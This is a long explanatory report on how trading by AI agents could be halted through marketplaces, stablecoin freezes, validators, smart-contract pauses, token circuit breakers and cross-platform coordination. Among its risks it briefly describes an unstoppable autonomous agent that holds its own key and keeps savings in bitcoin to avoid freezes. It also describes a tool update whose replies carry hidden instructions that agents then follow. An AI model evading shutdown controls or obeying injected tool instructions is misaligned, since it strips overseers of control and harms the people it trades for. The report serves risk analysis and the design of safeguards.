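Downloadable models are the most durable gap in these companies' control. A developer cannot switch off a model once somebody has a copy, and if the agent runs on its owner's computer, no cloud host can stop it either. Such an agent would lose little ability, as open models may lag the most advanced closed ones by only four to eight months, according to Breeden. A model provider's halt could therefore push determined users towards agents that nobody can stop centrally, and some users might keep using them afterwards.

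Direct deals between businesses are another gap. Suppose a manufacturer's agent and a haulier's agent agree on a freight contract by email, without using a marketplace or a card, and payment is due in 30 days. If banks or payment networks halted agents' payments that day, the contract would still stand and the lorry would still leave. If the halt lasted a month, it would harm the haulier, who had already done the work.

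A joint halt is most practical for consumer shopping through the large companies' own products, where the operator, the model provider and sometimes the cloud host are the same firm. Meta, for example, could stop Muse without asking anyone. A halt would be much less effective for agents that trade for a profit, because their owners lose money every minute they are paused and have the strongest reason to prepare a way around it.

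A halt also does more collateral harm as more firms join it. If a model provider disables whole accounts, it stops customer service and medical paperwork as well as shopping. A card network that halts only agent tokens does much less harm, but it misses agents that use ordinary card details. The firms could reduce the harm by agreeing in advance which requests and payments count as agent trade, but this again depends on agents identifying themselves.

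The companies also have commercial reasons to halt agents or let them keep trading. Amazon says it blocks agents for security, privacy and transparency. But it earned $68 billion from advertising last year, about a tenth of its revenue, according to TechSpot, and an agent that goes straight to a product may never look at an advertisement. Amazon also launched its own agents in 2025. Its stated concerns may be sincere, but an outsider could not easily tell whether Amazon had halted agents for safety or to weaken a competitor. In *Amazon's fight with Meta*, Bishop (2026) asks whether the big platforms will agree on rules for agents.

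Card networks have the opposite incentive, because they earn fees on the payments agents make. A group that included both Amazon and Visa might struggle to agree on when trouble is serious enough to halt trading, since stopping other companies' agents would protect Amazon's business but reduce Visa's fees.

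## Halting trade on blockchains and in smart contracts

Agents that pay in stablecoins do not need a card or a marketplace account, so Visa and Amazon cannot stop them by blocking one. The payments are made on a blockchain, where computers called *validators* check each transaction and add it to a shared ledger. Much of the trade there runs through *smart contracts*, programs stored on the ledger that carry out their terms automatically.

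Algithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, points out that blockchain transactions are irreversible and that whoever holds an account's private key controls its money. A bank can cancel the token that stands in for the café's card, but if the café's agent holds a private key and misbehaves, the owner has to move the money to a new account before the agent spends it.

People have still stopped activity on blockchains many times. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) observes that many projects are decentralized in name only, and that whoever really controls a project can often halt it. There are four main methods of halting activity.

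| Method | Who holds the power | What it stops | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause function in a contract | Usually a few people who share keys | One program or one token | Copies of the program, and everything else on the chain |
| Issuer's freeze | The company that issues the token | That token in chosen accounts | Money that the owner has already swapped for something else |
| Validators' agreement | Enough of the chain's validators | One account or the whole chain | Other chains |
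| Breaker in the token | A rule, with settings that token holders choose | All transfers of the token | Trade that never moves the token |

### Pause functions and the Balancer theft

A pause function is a switch that a contract checks before it does anything else. When the switch is on, the contract rejects every trade. The developers specify who can flip it. Often this is a group whose members each hold a key, and a set number of them, such as four of six, must sign. *End-user Comprehension of Transfer Risks in Smart Contracts* (2024) examined 78 leading tokens on Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, and found a pause function in 15 of them.

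Users do not want a contract's developers to be able to lock up their money forever, so some projects limit the power to pause contracts. Lido, a large Ethereum staking service, has a contract called CircuitBreaker. The token holders who govern Lido appoint a pauser for each protected contract, and each pause lasts a limited time, according to *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics* (2026). Balancer, a decentralized exchange, could pause some of its pools, the pots of tokens that customers trade against, only for a set period after their launch.

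That limit mattered on 3 November 2025, when attackers used a rounding error to drain more than $100 million from Balancer's pools on nine blockchains, as Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) reports. Rekt's *Balancer* reports that emergency controls run by the monitoring firm Hypernative activated on every affected network within 20 minutes of the first alert. A minute later, Balancer had frozen every newer pool it could pause. But the attackers went on emptying the older "v5" pools, whose pause windows had expired. In a public statement quoted by FXStreet (2025), Balancer confirmed that many of the pools were "outside the pause window".

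Balancer later reported in its post-mortem that $121.1 million was stolen, of which $45.7 million was protected or recovered, according to AMBCrypto's *Balancer recovers $45.7M after $121M hack*. The pauses were only partly responsible for saving that money. Friendly hackers also moved funds out of the attacker's reach, and token holders took emergency measures.

Balancer could not pause exchanges that had copied its software. Its code is public, and Bankless cites a count of 27 such exchanges. Attackers took $3.4 million from one on the Sonic network and $283,000 from another on Optimism. An agent marketplace built from public contracts would have the same weakness, since anyone who disliked its pause function could publish a copy without it.

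A contract can also restrict trading without halting it. *ASAS-BridgeAMM* (2026) describes an exchange connected to a bridge, a system that moves tokens between blockchains. When messages from the other chain arrive late, the exchange lowers the value it gives to bridged tokens, tightens its price limits and caps withdrawals. In a replay of 547 days of past data, this reduced the worst losses from bridge failures by 73%. The replay could not show how traders would respond to the limits, so live results might be worse.

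### What a stablecoin issuer can freeze

The company that issues a stablecoin can usually block particular accounts from moving it. The largest test of this power came on 29 October 2026, when hackers stole about $6.36 billion from the crypto exchange Binance. EconoTimes' *Binance Probes Wider Breach After Estimated $6.3 Billion Theft* (2026) reports that the theft began at 20:05 UTC and involved transfers on ten blockchains.

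Tether froze 971 million of its dollar tokens at 21:01, and Circle froze 823 million of its USDC three minutes later, according to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026), citing figures from the blockchain analysts TRM Labs. Ripple followed at 22:01 and World Liberty Financial at 22:10. Each company acted for its own token. By 00:30, they and others had stopped about $2.7 billion.

The thief held about $2.4 billion in bitcoin and ether, which no company can freeze. To get out of tokens that issuers could freeze, the thief sold about 325 million of Tether's tokens for ether, paying more than 10% above the market price. Agents would probably also switch tokens if an issuer threatened to halt their payments, and they could do it in seconds.

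Circle did not act in time when hackers robbed the trading platform Drift in April 2026. The hackers took about $285 million within 12 minutes, then moved about $232 million in USDC from the Solana blockchain to Ethereum through Circle's own transfer system, Gizmodo (2026) reports. According to Unchained, the transfers went on for several hours during the American working day, and the thieves held the USDC for one to three hours before converting it.

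Drift's customers blamed Circle (Fortune, 2026), which now faces a lawsuit. Circle's chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, replied that the company freezes accounts when law enforcement or a court orders it to. According to Blockworks' *Frozone of DeFi*, he thinks a company that decided by itself would face "a moral quandary" and could act before such an order only if the law protected it when a suspected theft turned out not to be one.

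Circle's position has a practical weakness, because stablecoins move in seconds and court orders take far longer. ICIJ reports that New York prosecutors complained to senators that Circle refused to freeze tokens without an order, even when law enforcement asked. But Allaire's worry about mistakes is reasonable. CryptoSlate's *Circle’s USDC freeze powers face fresh scrutiny* describes complaints that Circle froze 16 working business accounts because of a sealed civil case, days before it let the Drift money through.

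After the Binance theft, Circle said it had frozen the 823 million "in coordination with law enforcement". Waiting for officials therefore need not take hours, at least when the theft is the largest on record and widely followed.

### Where an x402 payment can be stopped

Freezes matter for agents because x402, the payment protocol for software, usually runs on USDC. A purchase has four steps:

1. The agent asks a website for something, such as a weather forecast. The site answers with the web's standard code 402, "payment required", and gives a price and an account to pay.
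2. The agent signs a permission to move exactly that amount before a stated time, and sends its request again.
3. A service called a facilitator checks the signature, submits the payment to the blockchain and covers the transaction fee.
4. The site delivers the forecast.

The facilitator could refuse to submit payments, but the seller can switch to another facilitator or submit them itself. Circle could block the agent's account, but its owner would lose only the balance and can open a new account in seconds at almost no cost. Blocking a seller's account works better, because customers need a stable account to send payments to.

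Circle's contract also has a pause function for the whole token. Using it on one blockchain would stop every USDC payment there, by agents and by people. Exchanges and lending programs would also be unable to move the USDC they hold, so Circle would need a more serious reason than a minor burst of trading between agents.

If an owner shuts down an agent after it has signed a payment permission, the facilitator can still submit the payment until the permission expires. Developers can limit this risk by setting a short expiry time, and the sums are usually tiny.

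Allen and colleagues argue that the crypto industry has shown agents can pay this way, but still has to show with numbers that it is better for them than ordinary payment systems.

### Validators that block an account or stop a chain

A blockchain can add transactions only when enough validators agree. Many chains require agreement from validators representing two-thirds of the stake, which is the money that validators and their backers have locked up. Validators representing a little over a third of the stake can therefore block a transaction by refusing it.

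Validators on the Sui blockchain refused transactions from an attacker's two accounts on 22 May 2025, after the attacker took $223 million from an exchange called Cetus. This trapped $162 million, according to The Defiant, but about $61 million had already gone.

Returning the trapped money was harder than blocking it, because nobody had the attacker's signature. At Cetus's request, the Sui Foundation organised a validator vote on a change to Sui's software, leaving its own stake out. For the change to pass, more than half of the stake had to vote yes or no, and more stake had to vote yes than no. The vote opened five days after the theft and closed two days later, with 90.9% of the stake in favour. The new software let a chosen account act as the attacker's for two transactions written in advance. The money went to an account that needed four of six keys, with Cetus, the Foundation and the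 auditor OtterSec holding two each.

Less than 1% voted against, which The Defiant attributes to worries about decentralization. The vote was careful but covered only what to do with the money. Validators had already frozen the accounts without a vote, and they could hardly have waited a week for one.

BNB Chain, a blockchain that Binance started, stopped completely in October 2022 after an attacker exploited its bridge to create 2 million BNB tokens, worth about $570 million at the time. The chain's team contacted the 26 active validators one by one and asked them to stop, which took longer because they were in different time zones. About $100 million had moved to other chains before the halt. The chain was down for roughly eight hours, and users complained that a supposedly decentralized chain had stopped at its team's request.

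Berachain's validators also halted their chain about two hours into the Balancer theft, because its main exchange ran on a copy of Balancer's code. About $12 million was at risk. A founder known as Smokey the Bera admitted that the decision might be contentious and said that Berachain was less decentralized than Ethereum day to day (The Block, *Berachain halts network to conduct emergency hard fork*, 2025). Prominent crypto figures mostly praised the halt.

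The cause of the theft was still unclear when the validators acted. One analyst told The Block that a faulty permission check was responsible, but Trail of Bits later identified the rounding error. The validators could stop the loss without knowing the cause, but the developers had to know it before they could restart safely.

Berachain was offline for about 30 hours. The fix reached validators early on 4 November, but the chain had to wait for the companies that connect apps to it to upgrade too, according to The Block's *Berachain distributes hard fork binary to address Balancer V2 exploit* (2025). Nearly all the money came back because somebody who reportedly claimed to be behind the exploit offered to return it and signed the transfers before the restart, according to Collymore's *Berachain reports that nearly all funds lost in the Balancer-linked exploit*. The chain's foundation reported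 no damage to unrelated apps, but a fault in one exchange had kept their users from trading for more than a day.

### A council that can move somebody else's money

Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, has a Security Council of twelve people, any nine of whom can change its core contracts immediately. The council used this power in April 2026 against a thief who had taken $292 million from the crypto project KelpDAO. According to Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the council added a function to one contract that let it act as the thief's account, moved 30,766 ether to an address that only a governance vote can unlock, and then removed the function, all in one operation.

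The ether was worth about $71 million, according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026). The theft happened over the weekend and the council acted late on Monday night, so the thief had left the ether there for at least nearly a day. Value The Markets' *KelpDAO and LayerZero Dispute Over $292 Million Exploit*, citing the analysis firm Chainalysis, reports that KelpDAO had also paused its own contracts, which helped prevent a second theft of $95 million.

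Members of Arbitrum's forum welcomed the rescue and then asked about the limits of the council's power. One noted that the same power could move anybody's money. Several wanted published rules on when the council may act and who may ask it to. The council used the power again after the Binance theft, about four hours after the breach began, and took back roughly $30 million.

| Case | Who acted | Time before they acted | Share of the money stopped or recovered |
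|---|---|---|---|
| BNB Chain, 2022 | Validators | Hours | About 80% |
| Cetus on Sui, 2025 | Validators | Too late for about $61 million | 73% |
| Balancer, 2025 | Keyholders, friendly hackers, token holders | About 20 minutes after the first alert, for newer pools | 38% |
| Berachain, 2025 | Validators | About 2 hours | Nearly all |
| KelpDAO, 2026 | Arbitrum's council | Nearly a day or more | 24% |
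| Binance, 2026 | Mostly stablecoin issuers | 56 minutes | 42% |

Speed does not explain the last column well. Issuers and keyholders acted faster than the validators, but much of what the thieves took from Binance and Balancer was outside their control. All of these cases are thefts, where almost everybody agrees that somebody should act.

### When validators closed a market

The March 2025 dispute at Hyperliquid was closer to a trading halt. Hyperliquid is an exchange that runs on its own blockchain and offers perpetual futures, which are bets on a token's price with no end date. A trader built a large bet against a small token called JELLY and let it fail, which forced a fund that pools Hyperliquid users' money to take over the bet. Buyers then pushed up JELLY's price, and the fund's paper loss passed $10 million.

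Hyperliquid's validators voted the same day to close the market. They settled the bets near the trader's entry price, far below the market price, and the fund ended with a profit of about $700,000. The Hyper Foundation promised to compensate traders, except those whose accounts it had flagged.

Gracy Chen, who runs the rival exchange Bitget, called the decision unprofessional and compared Hyperliquid to FTX, which collapsed in 2022. She had a commercial interest in criticizing a competitor, but the objection does not depend on that interest. The validators chose both when to halt trading and the price at which everyone's positions closed, and the fund that gained belonged to their own exchange's users. The trader was trying to exploit the rules, but people who had simply bet on JELLY to rise also could not exit at the market price.

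### A breaker inside the token

All these halts needed somebody to make a decision or set off an emergency control. *Mitigating Flash Crashes in DeFi*, a 2026 Financial Cryptography workshop paper by Preston Vander Vos of Circle, proposes building an automatic halt into the token. He argues that nobody controls all the exchanges where a token trades, but every exchange on a blockchain has to call the token's own contract to move it.

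The contract stores a time, `pauseUntil`, and rejects any transfer before then. When the breaker trips, it sets `pauseUntil` to five minutes ahead. Nobody can move the token on any decentralized exchange until that time, when transfers resume automatically.

Vander Vos describes three ways to trip the breaker. The contract can check the price on every transfer through an *oracle*, a service that feeds outside data to contracts. This misses nothing but makes each transfer slower and more expensive. An outside service can watch the price and call the contract when it falls too far, which is cheaper but gives that service the power to halt the token. Or the contract can check only after a certain time, number of transfers or volume of trade, which leaves gaps that an attacker could use.

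In his design, each token's holders would vote on how large a price fall trips the breaker, and they would pay for the price data. He argues for the design from reasoning alone and gives no test results, such as a replay of past crashes, a count of false halts or a measurement of the extra fees.

The check on every transfer also has a technical problem. When an Ethereum transaction fails, the blockchain discards every change it made, so if a transfer trips the breaker and then fails, the new `pauseUntil` is lost. The contract could instead report that the transfer did not happen and let the transaction finish, but most exchanges cancel the whole trade when they get such a report, which also erases the pause. The breaker would still reject trades while the oracle showed a large fall, but the five-minute pause would never start. The outside service avoids this because its call to the contract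 only sets the pause, so it can succeed.

A token that exists on several blockchains must be halted on all of them. Vander Vos would have the contract on one chain send a message to the others. Ethereum usually takes about 13 minutes or more to make a transaction final, so if the messaging service waits for that, the five-minute pause on Ethereum would end before the other chains began theirs. A faster service might occasionally pass on a halt that Ethereum later drops, but a mistaken five-minute pause is a smaller problem than a late one.

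Vander Vos calls the control impossible to bypass, which is true of transfers, but a lot of trade doesn't involve any. Customers of an exchange such as Binance trade tokens that stay in the exchange's own accounts, and only its private records change. Perpetual futures follow a token's price without moving the token. Somebody can also lock a token in a contract and issue a substitute, which people could keep trading during the pause. Bitcoin and ether have no token contract to put a breaker in.

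An agent's owner can put a breaker on the agent itself without anyone else's agreement. *Agentic, Context-Aware Risk Intelligence in the Internet of Value* (2026) describes a live test in May 2026 in which an automated trading engine on Solana paused itself after a 30% drop within 600 seconds. Other traders could keep trading. The engine also had a daily spending limit, and someone had to approve each increase. The pool it traded in held only a few thousand dollars. After the pause, the operators reset the breaker to measure from the pool's new, lower level. If they did that after every pause, the breaker would measure each fall separately, and two falls of 30% would add up to 51%.

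### The crash of 10 October 2025

On 10 October 2025, President Trump threatened a huge rise in tariffs on Chinese goods, and traders sold risky assets. Bitcoin fell by about 10% within minutes, Solana's token by 40% and Trump's own token by more than 60%, according to the newsletter writer Molly White. Within about a day, exchanges had forcibly closed more than $19 billion of bets, the most on record, without any market-wide halt in trading.

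The forced selling came from trading with borrowed money. A trader with $1,000 can control $10,000 of bitcoin on many exchanges, and a 10% fall wipes out the $1,000. The exchange sells the position while some of the $1,000 is left. The sale lowers the price a little more, which brings the next trader to the same point. The $19 billion is the size of the positions, so at ten times leverage the traders' own stake would have been about $1.9 billion.

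Supporters of halts want to interrupt this cycle with a pause that would give traders time to add money and buyers time to return. After an earlier crash in March 2020, Tushar Jain of the investment firm Multicoin Capital proposed an industry-wide alliance of circuit breakers, according to CryptoSlate's *Is this the best way*. Many people objected that it would only delay losses and that it contradicted the purpose of cryptocurrencies.

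Whether a pause helps depends on where the price goes next. Suppose somebody has borrowed $70 against tokens worth $100, and the lender's program sells the tokens if their value drops below $85. With trading open, the program sells at about $80 and the lender gets its money back. Suppose instead that a circuit breaker halts trading at $84 for five minutes. If the price elsewhere recovers to $95, the borrower keeps the tokens and the pause has prevented a needless sale. If the price falls to $60, the lender can sell only after the pause and loses $10. Prices recovered part of their losses after 10 October, which favours the supporters of pauses, but nobody knew this would happen when the selling started.

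The best case for a halt that day was on Binance, where USDe, a token meant to be worth a dollar, fell to about 65 cents while it stayed close to a dollar on other large markets. Binance valued customers' collateral at its own price, so it closed positions that were sound at the price everywhere else. It later paid about $283 million in compensation. Binance could have prevented much of this on its own by pausing that market or by having a rule to compare its prices with those on other exchanges.

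A halt of everything on one exchange would have been riskier. Many professional traders bet that a price will rise on one exchange and fall on another, so that gains on one offset losses on the other. If the exchange with the winning bet halts, they cannot withdraw the gain to support the losing bet, and the open exchange closes the losing bet. Something similar may have happened after the Binance theft. According to Novaknown, some traders could not add money while deposits were frozen and lost their positions.

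Trade is less likely to dry up by itself in a crypto crash than it was in Frankfurt, because the programs that close positions on the open exchanges sell as soon as the price they follow falls far enough. A token-level breaker would not have applied to most of the $19 billion in bets, since those were mainly perpetual futures.

A market can also be slowed without a halt. *Elastic Circuit Breakers*, an essay on Solana's website, proposes letting traders cancel an order for a short time after it is matched. This period is zero in a calm market and grows with volatility. Buyers might offer better prices in a crash because they could back out of a mistake, but a seller who needs cash at once could not be sure that any sale would hold.

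### When a share stops and its token does not

Tokenized shares link blockchain markets to the stock market's trading halts. On 17 September 2026, the SEC exempted certain blockchain venues for tokenized American shares from the definition of an exchange for five years, according to WilmerHale's *The Innovation Exemption Arrives* (2026). The exemption is conditional and covers only venues that control who may take part. It also lets liquidity providers, who supply the tokens and cash that others trade against, operate without registering as dealers, according to Law360's *SEC Issues Innovation Exemption For Tokenized Stock Trading*.

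Three venues had notified the SEC by 24 October, but the SEC's list does not confirm that any of them qualifies, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Exemption Leaves Tokenized-Stock Ledger Eligibility Unsettled* (2026). One named the Canton Network as its blockchain, and another named an Ethereum-compatible network. A stock exchange must follow a market-wide halt because its own rulebook requires it. An exempt venue is not an exchange in that sense, so its duty to stop trading a halted share must come from the exemption's conditions or the venue's own contracts.

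The SEC's exemption covers *automated market makers*, contracts that set prices with a formula. The usual formula keeps constant the product of the number of tokens and the amount of cash in a pool. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 tokens of a stock and $100,000, so the price is $100. The stock exchange halts trading in the stock after bad news, and worried holders sell 250 tokens to the pool. It now holds 1,250 tokens, and must hold $80,000 to keep the product the same. The sellers have received $20,000, or $80 per token, and the price is now $64.

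Normally, someone would buy the cheap tokens and sell the share at $100, which would bring the pool's price back toward the share's. During the halt nobody can sell the share, so the pool's price stays at $64. This may be a good estimate of the bad news or only the result of 250 nervous sales. A lending program that takes its prices from the pool will start selling borrowers' collateral at that price.

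Tokenized shares may not stop trading automatically when the stock exchange halts the underlying shares. Unlike the fast traders in Frankfurt, a liquidity pool keeps offering a price until it runs out of buyers and sellers or the people who supplied its money withdraw it. To stop when the share does, the contract needs a pause function and a reliable signal that the exchange has halted trading.

Exchanges' own plans avoid the problem to different degrees. In September 2025, Nasdaq asked the SEC to let it trade ordinary and tokenized versions of a share in the same order book, where one halt would stop both. In January 2026, the New York Stock Exchange announced plans for a separate platform for tokenized securities that would be open 24 hours a day, seven days a week. A share's token could then trade on a Sunday, when the share itself isn't trading and there is no share trading to halt or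 take a price from.

### Proposals to write a constitution for agents

Some researchers would build the power to halt trading into an agent economy from the start. Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, propose a blockchain system that divides power in three: agents write the rules for their joint work as smart contracts, ordinary software carries them out, and humans judge disputes. Every agent has a human owner who is responsible for it.

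In this design, a contract called the Guardian freezes work that looks suspicious, even if the humans do nothing. Humans set the threshold for a freeze, and the agents cannot change it. The proposal thus prevents those who might cause trouble from deciding what counts as trouble, a safeguard that was missing when Hyperliquid's validators closed the JELLY market.

Ruan and Zhang's plan is still a proposal. The experiment they set out tests whether 50 to 1,000 agents sharing a pool of resources cooperate, not whether a freeze can stop a crisis. The design also depends on a few official agents that register members and turn decisions into code, and Ruan and Zhang leave the question of how to make these agents accountable to the others for future work. Ruan's longer working paper, *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), extends the idea to a worldwide economy with a judicial body that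 reviews results before anything irreversible happens. Ruan works for the NetX Foundation, and the plan relies on a token called NETX, so the foundation would benefit if people adopted the plan.

A freeze that agents cannot override might also be impossible for people to correct. Balancer's keyholders lost the power to pause their older pools when a date written in the code passed, and people who write an agent economy's rules into contracts would also have to guess which powers they will need years later. Allen and colleagues list the opposite failure, an autonomous agent that nobody can stop, among the risks of combining AI with blockchains. Such an agent could hold its own key, pay for its own computing and trade through contracts without a pause function. Validators could still refuse its transactions if enough of them agreed, and an issuer could freeze its stablecoins, but the agent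 could avoid that freeze by keeping its savings in bitcoin.

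## How separate operators could halt together

Blockchain validators can stop a chain together because they all keep the same ledger. Separate marketplaces can coordinate only by sending each other messages, which can arrive late or not at all. Computer scientists have proved that this limits what the marketplaces can guarantee about stopping at the same moment.

### Two generals and one messenger

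In 1978, the computer scientist Jim Gray described the problem as a puzzle about two generals. Their divisions wait on separate hills, with the enemy in the valley between them. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture him.

General A sends General B a message to attack at dawn, and it arrives. A doesn't know this, so A will not attack until B confirms. B sends a confirmation, but cannot tell whether it arrived and knows that A will not attack without it. B therefore needs A to confirm the confirmation, and so on.

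*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) shows that no number of confirmations is enough to guarantee a coordinated attack. Suppose a plan needed five delivered messages to work. Whoever sends the fifth must attack without knowing whether it arrived. Since the plan never lets one general attack alone, the other must attack even if the fifth message is lost, so four would have been enough. The same argument removes the fourth message and each one before it, until B has to attack without ever having heard of the plan. A plan that rules out a lone attack is therefore one in which nobody attacks. The generals cannot even guarantee that if one attacks, the other will eventually follow.

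Two marketplaces face the two generals problem if each will close only when it is certain that the other will. The proof that they can't reach that certainty depends on conditions that operators can change.

One condition is that the network may lose any message. Suppose instead that it delivers every message, and that each platform receives a halt order between 40 and 100 milliseconds after somebody sends it. A platform that receives the order then knows that every other platform receives it at most 60 milliseconds before or after it does, so they can all stop within 60 milliseconds of one another. Halpern and Moses argue that practical systems can never be exactly simultaneous, because it is always somewhat uncertain when a message arrives and when a machine starts to act.

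The generals in the two generals problem also require certainty. If the network loses one message in ten and A sends five copies, the chance that B receives none is one in 100,000, assuming the losses are independent. A single outage could still stop all five copies.

Lastly, the generals do nothing if they hear nothing. Operators could reverse this rule with permits that expire quickly, like an agent's short-lived credential. Each platform could trade only while it held a 30-second permit, and a central office would order a halt by not renewing the permits. A lost message could not keep a platform open, so every platform that followed the rule would stop within 30 seconds, give or take the error in its clock. But a lost renewal would close a healthy platform, and a failure at the office would close them all.

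### Four ways to organise a halt

Suppose five marketplaces want to be able to stop a stampede of agents that keep switching between them. They could set up a hub that collects figures from each platform, decides whether to halt trading, and sends out a signed order. Each platform would check the signature, stop taking new deals and confirm. The hub could resend the order to any platform that had not confirmed, and publish the name of any that still did not respond.

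A hub can match the agents that leave one site with those that arrive at another, so it is the design most likely to detect a stampede. But anyone who hacks the hub can close all five markets or keep them open through a crisis. If the hub fails, nobody can order a halt. The platforms also have to agree on who runs it.

In another design, each platform halts trading when a published number passes a set limit, without anyone ordering it to. For example, a publisher could post every second how many agents have changed marketplace in the past minute, and each platform would stop when the count passed 50,000. The American price bands work in a similar way. Outsiders could check each halt against the published number. This design removes the hub's discretion, but it still needs an office like the hub to collect the platforms' figures.

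A public signal fails if platforms read different numbers. If the count reaches 50,012 for one second and then drops to 49,990, a platform that missed that update stays open while the others close. The publisher could prevent this by leaving the alarm on for several minutes and naming a time for everyone to stop. Halpern and Moses show that a shared clock helps. If every message arrives within a known delay and includes the time it was sent, there is a moment when everyone knows that everyone has received it. However, if the published number is wrong, all five markets would still close.

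The platforms could also halt whenever the largest marketplace does, much as other exchanges halt trading in a share when its primary listing exchange does. This needs no new institution, but trouble that starts on a smaller site may not trigger a halt, and the largest marketplace may have commercial reasons to halt or to stay open. The other platforms also have to tell a deliberate halt from a crash of its website, so the largest marketplace would need to sign a statement that it had halted.

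If the venue that leads in setting prices halts alone, the lead can also pass to another venue. *The Random Walk of High Frequency Trading* (Aldrich, Heckenbach and Laughlin, 2014) compared futures on the S&P 500, which trade near Chicago, with the index fund SPY, which trades on exchanges in New Jersey. Between 2010 and 2012, the futures mattered about six times as much as the fund in setting the price. A halt in the futures alone could have moved price-setting to New Jersey, where the exchanges are close together, so trading could have sped up. In the study's model, the round trip to Chicago, about 8 milliseconds at the speed of light, limits how fast trades can follow one another. Without that limit, the model puts volatility at more than twice as high. The model extrapolates from periods without major news, so it is weak evidence about a crisis, but it gives a reason to coordinate halts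 even when one venue clearly leads. Regulators had imposed common limits by April 2013.

The fourth design has no central operator. A platform that detects trouble sends a signed alert to the other four, and every platform stops once it has counted alerts from three of the five. A hacker would have to take over several platforms to cause a false halt. If every platform alerts every other, five platforms send 20 messages, but a hundred would send 9,900.

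The weakness here is that platforms can count different numbers of alerts. Suppose A, B and C all raise the alarm, but C's alert never reaches D and E. A, B and C count three alerts and close, while D and E count only two and stay open. Each platform that closes could fix this by forwarding the signed alerts it counted, so that D would need to hear from only one of the three. Forwarding would also help if C were dishonest and had alerted only the rivals it wanted to close. Halpern and Moses mention protocols for a related problem in which all the honest computers decide within a fixed time of one another. Even with forwarding, three marketplaces may never recognise the same stampede unless they pool their figures.

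### What slow platforms cost

Some platforms will stop faster than others, whichever design they choose. Suppose each of the five makes 400 deals a second, and all receive the halt order at the same moment.

| Platform | Stops after | Deals that slip through | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 second | 400 | 1% |
| B | 2 seconds | 800 | 2% |
| C | 5 seconds | 2,000 | 5% |
| D | 30 seconds | 12,000 | 31% |
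| E | 60 seconds | 24,000 | 61% |

In all, 39,200 deals still go through, 92% of them on the two slowest platforms. Stopping A, B and C instantly would prevent only 3,200 of these deals, while stopping E in five seconds, as C does, would prevent 22,000. Each extra second before the order goes out adds 2,000 deals, because all five platforms are still trading.

These figures assume that a halted platform's customers wait. If they all move to platforms that are still open, the total stays at 2,000 deals a second, and 120,000 go through before E stops. For the last 30 seconds, E handles all 2,000 deals a second, five times its normal load.

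The operators could avoid that surge by agreeing to stop together 60 seconds after the order, when even E is ready. This would also let 120,000 deals through, but spread evenly over the five platforms. If customers would have waited rather than switched platforms, a simultaneous halt would let through about three times as many deals as a staggered one. Waiting to stop together therefore makes more sense when the main danger is a rush to the last open seller. If every deal does harm, as when agents are acting on false information, it makes more sense for each platform to stop as fast as possible.

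### Why a platform might stay open

The delays in the table are unintentional, but a platform may also choose to stay open. A simple game with invented payoffs shows why. Two platforms face a crisis, and each decides whether to halt without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs are profits or losses in any unit.

| | B halts | B stays open |
|---|---|---|
| **A halts** | A −1, B −1 | A −5, B +1 |
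| **A stays open** | A +1, B −5 | A −4, B −4 |

If B halts, A gains 1 by staying open and loses 1 by halting. If B stays open, A loses 4 by staying open and 5 by halting. Each platform does better by staying open whatever the other does, so both stay open and lose 4 each, although they would have lost only 1 each if both had halted. A perfect messaging system would not help, because each platform already knows what the other will do.

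A penalty for staying open can change the result, depending on its size. If it is above 2, halting is better whatever the other platform does. A penalty between 1 and 2 can make things worse for one of them. Suppose the penalty is 1.5. If its rival halts, a platform loses 0.5 by staying open and 1 by halting, so it prefers to stay open. If its rival stays open, it loses 5.5 by staying open and 5 by halting, so it prefers to halt. The likely outcome is that one closes and the other takes its customers. The threshold of 2 applies to the penalty a platform expects, so if it thinks it has an even chance of avoiding the penalty, the penalty has to be above 4.

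The platforms could create the penalty themselves by each depositing money with a neutral party, which would pay it to the others if the depositor stayed open during a halt. Reid and colleagues suggest using smart contracts in a similar way, so that agents can make enforceable promises. But a platform that expects to gain from the next crisis has no reason to pay a deposit.

Platforms could also keep an agreement to halt because they expect further crises. A platform that stays open while the other halts gains 2 compared with halting too. If the other platform then never cooperates again, the first does 3 worse in every later crisis than it would have. That threat is enough to deter both platforms if each gives the next crisis at least 40% as much weight as the present one. They may give it less if crises are years apart or if they might not survive until the next one.

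The payoffs change if trade doesn't move to the open platform, as it mostly did not in the German share data. Suppose a platform that stays open alone then loses 2, because few customers arrive and the crisis continues. Each platform now does better by doing what the other does, and with these numbers it will halt if it thinks the other is only slightly more likely than not to halt. This makes the generals' problem much easier, because a message that gets through 99 times out of 100 is more than enough to coordinate a halt.

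### What operators have not yet agreed

Reid and colleagues consider the parts of a cross-platform halt well understood. For example, software registries can already withdraw a bad version, and cybersecurity teams know how to respond to an incident together. But the researchers found that no standards body had convened the operators to build such halts by August 2026. The operators also lack legal cover for acting jointly.

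A halt may have to involve more than marketplaces. In one of the study's hypothetical examples, many agents call the same public tool, perhaps one that supplies market prices, from a server that volunteers maintain. An attacker updates the tool to hide instructions in its replies, and within hours agents at dozens of unconnected organisations are following them. Closing the marketplaces would stop the deals, but the volunteers would have to withdraw the update before trading could safely resume, and they may have no contact with any marketplace.

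Operators would also have to agree on what "halt" means. Reid and colleagues warn that two organisations' agents can use the same word in different senses, and want shared frameworks to define terms such as "place order" and "authorise payment". Without a shared definition of "halt", one travel site might refuse new bookings but keep charging cards for old ones, while another might freeze both. An agent halfway through booking a flight and a hotel could then pay for the flight and lose the room.

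### The Conficker Working Group

The closest precedent for separate operators acting together is the campaign against Conficker, a computer worm that appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of Windows computers. Every day, each infected computer used a formula to generate 250 web addresses and tried to contact them for instructions. The worm's unknown author could compute the same list, so controlling a single address on it might be enough to command the machines. Researchers worked out the formula and set out to register or block every address first, because one gap could defeat the effort, as it could in a trading halt.

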